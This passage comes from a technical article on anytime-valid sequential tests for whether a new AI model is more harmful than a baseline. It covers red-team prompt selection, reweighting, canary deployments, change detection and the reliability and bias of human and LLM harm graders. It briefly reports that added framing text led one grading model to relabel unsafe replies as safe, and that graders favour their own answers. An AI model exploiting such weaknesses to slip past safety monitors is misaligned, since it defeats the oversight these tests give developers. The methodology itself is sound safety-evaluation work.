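| Routine | 90% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Hostile | 10% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
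| All | 100% | 1.40% | 1.25% |

Overall, the new model gives fewer severe responses, but a red team that uses only hostile prompts will find it worse. On those prompts, a monitor betting at this threshold will raise an alarm after about 800 comparisons on average if the two scores in each pair are independent.

This alarm correctly shows that the new model is more harmful on hostile prompts, but in this example the model would not cause more severe harm overall. The finding may still justify delaying a release, since hostile users may do more damage with a severe answer than routine users would.

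Choosing prompts adaptively doesn't in itself cause false alarms. If the new model is no worse on any kind of prompt, the strong null holds whichever kind the red team picks, even if it bases its choice on earlier results. Each comparison must use a fresh prompt of the chosen kind, to avoid clusters.

The overall ranking also depends on the share of hostile traffic. The new model's rate is 0.5 percentage points lower than the baseline's on routine prompts and 3 points higher on hostile ones, so it is worse overall once hostile prompts exceed one-seventh of traffic (about 14%). If an attack spreads online and raises the hostile share to 20%, the overall rates become 1.8% for the baseline and 2.0% for the new model, although neither model has changed.

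### Reweighting to the whole population

If the team knows how likely it was to choose each kind of prompt, it can correct for having chosen some kinds too often. Let π(k) be the share of traffic that is of kind k, and s_t(k) the probability that the team picks kind k for comparison t. The corrected bet is

1 + λw_t(k)D_t(z)/M, with w_t(k) = π(k)/s_t(k),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and M is a limit, fixed in advance, that the weight w_t(k) never exceeds. Dividing by M keeps the factor from becoming negative. The sampling probabilities cancel when we take the expected value, which leaves 1 plus λ/M times the difference between the models across all traffic. The bet is therefore valid for the hypothesis that the new model is no worse overall. The team may change the probabilities as it learns, provided that it sets them before each draw and selects prompts within each kind as they occur in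 real traffic.

Suppose the team divides its prompts equally between routine and hostile ones. Routine prompts then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and hostile ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. To confirm that the new model is better overall at this threshold, a gambler betting in its favour needs about 71,000 comparisons, only slightly more than the 68,000 needed when prompts are drawn at random from all traffic. A separate e-process for hostile prompts would detect the problem with them after about 1,600 comparisons in total, compared with 8,000 under random sampling.

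The correction works badly if the team almost never samples a common kind of prompt. If only 1% of its prompts are routine, each of them has a weight of 90, and confirming the overall improvement takes more than 3 million comparisons. If it uses no routine prompts, it can't learn how the models behave on them, whatever weights it applies. The team can guard against this by drawing at least half of all prompts at random from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at 2 or below.

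Reweighting is least suitable for human red teams, because nobody knows how likely a tester was to think of a particular attack, and the attack may have no measurable share of real traffic. Errors in the assumed traffic shares can also reverse the conclusion. If the team assumes that 10% of traffic is hostile when the true figure is 15%, it could conclude that the new model is better overall when it is slightly worse.

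### Auditing with two opposed null hypotheses

Another approach is to design the test around the search for a weak spot. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, published in May 2026, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues study an auditor who chooses each test case based on earlier results. They score one AI system, where higher scores are better, and define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a target q.

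The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses. The model's null is that the system has no failure mode. The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will settle on subgroups where the system fails. Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found a failure mode, but rejecting the auditor's null means only that the system has passed this audit, since a better auditor might have found something.

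To test the model's null, the auditor bets that the success rate in the chosen subgroup is below q. After each case, the auditor multiplies the wealth by the probability of the observed result at some lower success rate, divided by its probability at q. For example, with q = 0.85 and a lower rate of 0.50, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.50/0.15, or about 3.3, and a correct one by 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59. The auditor can estimate the lower rate from earlier cases. If the null is true, no bet on any subgroup has a positive expected profit, so the auditor can choose the next subgroup by any rule that uses only past results.

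An auditor usually starts by looking in the wrong places and loses money. Zhou and colleagues therefore also try versions that start a new gambler before every case. They divide the initial dollar among these gamblers using weights that are fixed in advance and add up to 1, so the gamblers' combined money is still an e-process.

The auditor's null is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can reject it with probability above α, even when it is false. This is because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still succeed within the budget, so their test of this null starts at case m. The two nulls can't both be true, so the team can run both tests at level α without a correction. As m grows, the hypotheses become exact opposites only if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists.

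The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. The target accuracy was 85%, but accuracy in chemistry was set lower, from 25–40% in the most severe case to 60–77% in the mildest. An adaptive auditor, a small neural network, learned from each result which questions the system was likely to get wrong. Among the methods that used this auditor, the one that combined restarts with an estimated success rate detected failures most often. An auditor that knew the failing subgroup from the start needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to detect the failure.

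Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan missed many failures, so the system frequently passed their audits. Each pass was formally correct, because the auditor's strategy had not uncovered a failure mode. But a developer could easily present a pass as evidence that the system was reliable, and Zhou and colleagues warn against such general claims when the auditor is weak.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the 83% target. The adaptive auditor sampled the weak categories more often without being told which they were, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The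 method with restarts and an estimated rate again had the highest power, except for an auditor with prior knowledge of weak categories. A third experiment, on classifying images of birds, gave similar results.

These experiments measure accuracy against a fixed target, so they don't show whether one model is more harmful than another. Testers could adapt the framework by betting on D instead of on correct answers. The null hypothesis would then be that the new model is no worse than the baseline on any subgroup with at least, say, 5% of traffic. The hostile prompts in the invented example make up 10% of traffic, so that null would be false. But if testers write their own prompts instead of sampling real ones, the failure they find may belong to a subgroup much smaller than the 5% minimum.

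### Running the baseline at the same time

Software companies deal with changing traffic by running the old and new versions side by side. Lindon, a researcher at Netflix, describes such "canary tests" in a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*. Before releasing an update to everyone, the company installs it on a small, randomly chosen group of devices and compares them in real time with a control group that runs the old version. If performance gets worse, the company aborts the release. Lindon considers these tests one of the clearest cases for anytime-valid methods over group-sequential ones, because the data arrive continuously and every delay harms more users.

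A single canary test may track hundreds of measures, and Lindon notes that these increasingly include scores that a language model gives to AI-generated output. A procedure called e-BH uses e-values to limit the expected share of alarms that are false, however closely the measures are related.

The same design works for testing a new AI model. If the developer randomly assigns users to the baseline or the new model, both models receive the same mix of prompts on average at every moment, so a rise in hostile prompts affects both. If the new model is no worse on hostile prompts and no worse on other prompts, the strong null remains true whatever the mix. Because only a small group of users receives the new model, fewer people are exposed to harm before the test raises an alarm.

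A stored baseline doesn't have this protection. Suppose a developer recorded the baseline's 1.40% rate of severe responses when 10% of traffic was hostile, and the hostile share has since risen to 20%. A new model that behaves exactly like the baseline will now have a rate of 1.8%, and a monitor that compares it with the old record will raise a false alarm after about 12,000 comparisons on average. Drift can also hide a real increase in harm. If the hostile share falls to 2%, a model that is 20% more harmful than the baseline on both kinds of traffic will have a rate of 1.3% and look safer than the recorded baseline.

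Reusing the same stored responses causes errors even if traffic never changes. Suppose the baseline model's true rate of severe responses is 1%, but by chance only 90 of 10,000 stored responses are severe instead of 100. If the monitor pairs each new response with one drawn at random from this store, repeats allowed, an equally harmful new model will look worse by 0.1 percentage points for as long as the test runs, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm. Since the store will contain too few severe responses almost half the time, the false alarm rate of an unlimited run approaches one half. The same error affects every later model compared with this store, so several alarms in a row would not be independent evidence.

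Using each stored response only once removes this second problem, but the responses eventually run out and traffic drift remains. A developer that cannot keep the baseline in service can instead replay recorded prompts through both models, as OpenAI did with its past coding tasks. Traffic drift can't favour either model in this comparison, but the result applies to the older traffic.

### Testing for any change

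The behavioural-shift audit by Richter and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tests whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a tolerance ε. A regulator could use it to check whether a company is still running the model the regulator certified.

The audit's neural network, φ, assigns a number to each behaviour score. If b is the baseline's score on a prompt and b′ the current model's, the wealth is multiplied by

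[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/exp(ε).

The distance between the two models is the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no larger than exp(ε), so the bet is valid.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on five groups of tasks mostly unrelated to toxicity, such as writing code and labelling parts of speech. Average toxicity rose in all five cases. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences differed most from the original, more than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

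The distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings was 0.0038, and this measurement was used to choose a strict tolerance. At the lowest tolerances, the audit detected all five fine-tuned versions in every run of 4,000 samples. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each version's true distance. For one version, 3 of 24 runs gave a false positive at two tolerance settings, more than the intended 5%, though so few false positives could be due to chance or to an error in the estimated distance.

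The tolerance, ε, is harder to interpret than a margin in percentage points, and it can make the audit miss rare harms. The test subtracts it from the logarithm of the wealth at every comparison. Suppose the score records only whether a response reached level 3, and the rate doubles from 1% to 2% with independent scores. The best possible bet would add about 0.0017 to the logarithm per comparison on average, less than half of a tolerance of 0.0038. The wealth would therefore shrink, and the audit would probably never detect the doubling.

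Even with no tolerance, a test for any change cannot replace a test for worse harm. In the translation experiment, the audit flagged a difference between Llama 3 and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, because Aya translated much better, with an average quality score of 0.297 compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. That alarm is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a certified model is still in place, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know whether the change is for better or worse.

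### Models that deteriorate late

A process that starts when monitoring begins can be slow to detect a much later change. Suppose both models score at least 3 on 1% of responses for 100,000 comparisons. Users then discover a new attack, and the new model's rate doubles to 2%. A gambler who stakes a fixed 1/3 of their wealth on each comparison tends to lose money before the change, because wins and losses are equally common and one of each multiplies the wealth by 4/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. By the time of the change, the original dollar has typically shrunk to about 10⁻⁵¹ dollars, and it takes about 69,000 more comparisons to raise an alarm.

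Estimating the stake from all past pairs works better, because the stake stays close to zero while the models are equally harmful. But after the change, the stake rises slowly because the 100,000 old comparisons outweigh the new ones. If the counts follow their expected values, the test raises an alarm after about 12,000 more comparisons. The delay is much longer if the new model was better at first. With an initial rate of 0.5%, the gambler would stake nothing for the next 50,000 comparisons.

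The remedy is to keep starting again. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, imagine a new gambler who arrives with $1 before every comparison. A monitor can track the gamblers' total wealth, or only the wealth of the richest. If they all make the same bets, and S_t is the factor for comparison t, the two quantities are

R_t = S_t(R_{t−1} + 1) and C_t = S_t × max(C_{t−1}, 1), with R₀ = C₀ = 0.

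These are versions of two classical change-detection methods, Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM. Some gambler always starts betting just after the new model deteriorates, and so has no losses to recover from the period when the model behaved well, however long that period was.

Adding a gambler at each comparison weakens the guarantee. After t comparisons, t gamblers have each brought $1, so under the strong null their expected total is at most t dollars instead of $1. Shin and colleagues show that if the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α dollars, the average number of comparisons before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/α. This does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and an endless comparison of two equally harmful models is certain to raise one. An alarm level of 20 would allow a false alarm every 20 comparisons on average, so the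 level must be far higher.

Evaluators can keep the original 5% limit by splitting $1 among the gamblers, as Zhou and colleagues do. The table compares the options for the doubling after 100,000 comparisons. Its figures are for independent scores and a single threshold, and the two methods with restarts use a fixed stake of 1/3.

| Method | Comparisons needed after the change | Limit on false alarms |
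|---|---|---|
| One process, fixed stake of 1/3 | 69,000 | 5% over the whole run |
| One process, stake estimated from all past pairs | 12,000 | 5% over the whole run |
| Restarts sharing $1 equally over a planned 200,000 comparisons | At most about 8,800 | 5% over the whole run |
| CUSUM e-detector with an alarm level of 100,000 | At most about 6,700 | One per 100,000 comparisons or fewer, on average |

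Shared restarts suit an evaluation with a planned end because they are only moderately slower and keep the stronger guarantee. They become less practical for a model that stays in service indefinitely, because each new gambler must receive a smaller share of the dollar. An e-detector's delay doesn't grow with the time already spent monitoring, and a developer can plan for its occasional false alarms.

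Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing badly in 2010–11. They set the alarm level at 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons. The e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The guarantee did not require the games to be independent or identically distributed.

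Some teams have no baseline to run, so they can watch only one model's scores over time. If they don't know its initial harm rate, they need a method that detects a change from any starting rate. Ramdas and colleagues describe one that uses confidence sequences built backwards from the present. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes another, which collects evidence against each distribution that could have produced all the data without a change, then takes the smallest result. But neither method can distinguish a more harmful model from more hostile users or a stricter grader using a single stream of scores.

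## Severity scores assigned by people and by models

Running the baseline alongside the new model protects the comparison from changes in traffic, but not from grading errors. The monitor uses grades from people or language models, both of which make mistakes, instead of a direct measurement of harm. Here, "true severity" means the level that a panel of experts with enough time and full information would choose under the rubric. An alarm about grades also applies to true severity if the grader's mistakes meet two conditions.

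### From grades to true severity

Let X* and X be the true severity and the grade of a response from the baseline, and let Y* and Y be the same for the new model. Let r_z(s) be the probability that a response of true severity s gets a grade above the threshold z. The argument has two premises.

1. The grader is even-handed. The probability r_z(s) depends only on true severity, so it is the same for both models, whatever has happened earlier in the run.
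2. Truly worse responses tend to get higher grades. At every threshold, r_z(s) never falls as s rises.

By the first premise, the two models' graded rates are averages of the same function:

P(X > z) = E[r_z(X*)] and P(Y > z) = E[r_z(Y*)].

By the second premise, that function never gives a worse response a lower value, so it is like the harm functions h used earlier to explain dominance. If the new model is truly no worse, X* dominates Y*, so the average of any such function is at least as high for the baseline. The grades then satisfy the no-worse null at every threshold, and the probability of an alarm is at most α.

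The grader can be inaccurate, whether too harsh, too lenient or erratic, as long as it treats both models alike and doesn't rank severe responses below mild ones. But an alarm at one graded threshold doesn't establish that the new model is truly worse at that threshold. For example, if the grader sometimes rates medium responses as critical, an increase in medium harm can produce an alarm at z = 3.

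### Why noise costs power

Suppose that a grader, with the same error rates for both models, catches 80% of the responses that truly reach level 3 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In the running example, the true rates of 1% and 2% become graded rates of 1.79% and 2.58%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.79, and the false flags add discordant pairs that give no evidence of a difference between the models. With independent scores, the monitor needs about 4,100 comparisons on average instead of 1,740. The false alarm rate stays below α.

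Noise can also hide a real increase completely. Suppose the grader puts 80% of truly high or critical responses above z = 2, but also 40% of low and medium ones. The new model has twice the baseline's rate of truly high or critical responses, but fewer low and medium ones. Its graded rate at this threshold is 4.0%, against 4.4% for the baseline, so it looks safer. Both premises hold, and a monitor at this threshold would never raise an alarm.

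True dominance implies graded dominance, but graded dominance does not imply true dominance. An alarm from a test on the grades is therefore better evidence about true severity than the absence of an alarm. Clearance has the same weakness, since a test on these grades could declare the new model safer at z = 2. The reversal cannot happen if true severity has only two levels and the grader flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, because the graded difference is then a fixed positive fraction of the true difference.

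### When a premise fails

Two models might both truly reach level 3 on 2% of responses, but the grader detects only 60% of the baseline's severe responses, because they are written in a polite, cautious style, and 90% of the new model's. The graded rates are then 1.2% and 1.8%, and the monitor raises a false alarm after about 4,900 comparisons on average. If the new model's style were the one that hid severity, and the detection rates were swapped, the new model could have a true rate of 3%, against 2% for the baseline, and both would have a graded rate of 1.8%. The monitor would then miss a real difference, and more data would not fix this error or the false alarm.

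The second premise can fail if a grader recognises crude threats but not the significance of expert technical advice. It might then rate a critical response as low and a medium one as medium. A new model that gave medium responses where the baseline gave critical ones would be safer, but the grader would rate it as more harmful.

Updating the grader midway can break the first premise. Suppose a team graded the baseline's responses in advance with a version that catches 60% of severe cases, then grades the new model's later responses with an updated version that catches 90%. The false alarm from the first example returns, even though neither version favours either model's style.

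Updating a grading model can change its scores a great deal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. One new version was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. A harm grader that gave nearly every response the same score could be unbiased between the AI models being compared and still leave the test almost no difference in severity to detect.

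The simplest protection is to grade both responses in a pair with the same version of the grader and to change versions only between pairs. Each version may have its own r_z, and the argument still holds if each version meets the two premises. A team that has to use stored grades can watch for changes in the grader separately. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) keeps a fixed set of "anchor" items with human labels and has the current grader score one of them at regular intervals. A second e-process tests whether the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels has moved from its starting value. Changes in the tested system cannot affect the anchor items, so an alarm from this e-process is evidence that the grader has changed.

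Li's rule attributes the main alarm to the grader if the anchor alarm comes before it or within a set window after it. The rule detected a version change in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the alarm to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. The anchors might not reveal whether the grader favours one of two models. To test for that, the anchor set would need responses from both models, and the grader's errors on each model's responses would have to be compared.

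### How reliably people and models grade harm

In Hu and colleagues' paired study at Microsoft, people graded the prompts as well as the responses. The response was less severe than its prompt in 61% of the 1,250 pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, 32 answered a harmless prompt. In one case, the model responded to a remark about the history of the thumbscrew by explaining how it breaks bones. Grading only the responses to harmful prompts would have saved money but missed 32 of the 141 harmful responses.

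Hu and colleagues then used F1 scores to compare two automated graders with the human labels for each of four kinds of harm. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a grader finds most of the harm and most of its flags are correct.

| Grader | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | Share of harmful labels found in responses | Share of response flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 32% | 39% |
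| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 48% | 23% |

Both graders labeled more than 93% of responses correctly, but only because nearly all the correct labels were "safe". GPT-5 made 233 false positives and 76 false negatives, and it recognized another 20 responses as harmful but chose the wrong level. Almost half of these errors involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the others involved alarming words that the grader took out of context. Adding examples from the data to the grading instructions did not close the gap.

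GPT-5 missed about half of the harmful labels in responses and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. If a grader had the same error rates at level 3, a monitor would need about 33,000 comparisons instead of 1,740 to detect the rise from 1% to 2%, even if the grader favored neither model.

People disagree too. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, annotators judging whether responses were harmful had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They differed in how harshly they rated prompts but ranked the categories of harm almost identically. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and extreme mismatches were almost absent. This suggests human grades are less noisy at the top of the scale, where errors matter most.

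Language models may rate harm more consistently than people without being more accurate. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes, and the models agreed with one another more than the people did. That agreement is misleading if the models make the same errors. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models' ratings of hate speech on social media with people's ratings. The models ranked the comments in much the same order, but they applied a higher threshold than people did for the gravest items, such as calls for violence or genocide. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to apply a higher threshold for hate speech in general. Switching to a more capable grader could therefore lower severity scores even if the behaviour of the model being graded stayed the same.

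The strongest evidence against even-handedness comes from tests of style. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added short framing text around harmful replies, leaving the replies unchanged. The most effective framing turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-4o-mini changed 39% of its verdicts on replies from the open model Vicuna, but only 8% on replies from GPT-4. Its errors therefore depended on which model had answered, so the first premise failed. Instructions to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content cut its overall rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

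*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. The graders' accuracy varied with the attack, the answering model and the topic, and on average was only slightly better than chance. That average overstates the problem for ordinary monitoring, because people labelled only responses that an automated grader had flagged, which left out the many easy refusals. But the result of a comparison of severe harm depends on those difficult cases.

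Automated grading works better in other settings. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's severity scores for simulated mental-health conversations agreed with two experts' verdicts in 87% and 80% of cases. A team therefore needs to check its grader on its own kind of data, separately for each model.

### Hiding the model's identity

Graders should not know which model wrote a response. The team can remove model names, show the two responses in random order and hide the monitor's current wealth from human reviewers, who might otherwise become stricter as the monitor neared an alarm.

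Models that grade answers tend to prefer their own, even when they can't see who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all the answers blind. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed that same answer. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so the models were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to the names. Models also favoured answers from models in their own family.

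Precise criteria do not solve this either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no criteria that a computer could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. Majority votes by graders from several model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Both studies measured the quality of answers, not harm, but they are a good reason not to use either of the compared models as the grader.

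Spot checks by people can reveal a grader's bias, but random checks find few severe cases. If 2% of responses are truly severe, 1,000 checks per model will include about 20 severe responses. That is barely enough to distinguish a grader that flags 90% of severe responses from one that flags 60%. Checking only flagged responses can't replace random checks, because it never finds the severe responses that the grader missed.

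### Combining human and machine grades

A team can build random human checks into the bet itself. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, give a general method that uses many cheap predictions and a few expensive labels. For the dominance test at one threshold, let M be the payoff D according to the machine grader and H the payoff according to people. The team checks each pair with a known probability π. With C equal to 1 if it checks the pair and 0 otherwise, the factor is

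1 + λ[M + (H − M)C/π].

For an unchecked pair, this is the ordinary bet on machine grades. For a checked pair, the second term corrects the machine's error, with extra weight to account for the unchecked pairs. C/π averages 1, so the machine grades cancel in expectation and leave 1 + λE[H]. The test is therefore valid for human grades even if the machine grader is biased, though a poor grader makes the corrections larger and the test slower.

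The factor must never be negative, so people can't check too rarely. By Csillag and colleagues' general rule, π must be at least 2λ/(1 + λ) for this bet. At the best stake in the running example, about 1/3, people would have to check half of all pairs. With λ = 0.1, they would have to check only 18%. If the machine grader were always right, the test would then take about 3,500 comparisons, of which people would check about 640, compared with 1,740 if people graded everything. Smaller stakes barely reduce the number of human checks further, because the test needs more comparisons as the stake falls. With the same π for every pair, the number stays near 600 however small λ is.

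π should be somewhat above the minimum, since at the minimum a single surprising check could reduce the wealth to zero. The team may choose π after seeing the machine grades, for example to check flagged pairs more often, as long as it then selects pairs at random with that probability. If reviewers instead pick whatever looks suspicious, π is unknown.

Other tools combine labels in batches. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that monitors batches of traffic, such as weekly samples. Its guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation, so each batch needs enough human labels, which is hard to achieve for rare, severe harms.

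With any of these methods, the conclusion is about human grades. To extend it to true severity, the team still has to assume that people are even-handed and tend to give worse responses higher grades.

### When grades arrive late

Human reviewers often look at the most alarming cases first. This is sensible for safety, but it can invalidate the test if the monitor adds pairs in the order that their grades arrive. Suppose two equally harmful models answer 2,000 prompts, and each gives about 20 responses at level 3 or above. Reviewers are worried about the new model, so they start with its flagged responses and the baseline's answers to the same prompts. Almost all of the first 20 or so discordant pairs then count against the new model. With a stake of 1/3, eleven such pairs in a row are enough to cause a false alarm.

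The guarantee fails because the order in which scores arrive depends on the outcome. Among pairs that come back early, the new model is more likely than the baseline to have exceeded the threshold. The opposite delay could lead evaluators to clear the new model wrongly. If severe cases need a second opinion, scores for harmless ones arrive first, and the new model may look safer while its worst responses are still under review.

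In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) study the same problem in online experiments. A new version of a product can change when customers buy as well as whether they buy, so the order of the data depends on which version each customer received. They prove that the usual estimate of the difference between versions then lacks the fair-game property that anytime-valid methods rely on. They solve this by building a separate confidence sequence for each version in calendar time and combining the two.

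For a monitor that compares harm scores, the remedy is simpler. The team numbers the pairs when it sends the prompts, and the monitor processes each pair only after both grades are in for that pair and every earlier one. Reviewers can still read severe cases first, and staff can act on them immediately, but the stakes must not depend on grades from pairs the monitor has not yet processed.

One slow review then holds up every later pair. If a grade never arrives, the team can set D to −1, the value least favourable to an alarm, at every threshold. This can only lower the wealth for that comparison, so the false alarm limit still holds. For clearance, the safe value is 1. Dropping the pair is not safe, because reviewers may be more likely to abandon difficult or severe cases.

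*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that its sequential method remains valid when reviews are delayed, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome, given what was known when the team requested the review. A delay caused by a busy week would meet that condition, but one caused by a rule that puts severe cases first would not.

Seeing grades early can also affect the decision to stop. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2025) shows that an e-process may lose its guarantee when people decide when to stop based on information that it leaves out. In one simulation, the average value at such a stopping time was 1.33, even though the null was true. If staff know that the next few pairs will reduce the gambler's wealth, they could stop just before processing them and report an inflated e-value. The 5% limit on alarms still holds, because it covers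 the wealth's whole path, but the team could not safely multiply the reported e-value by the result of a later run.
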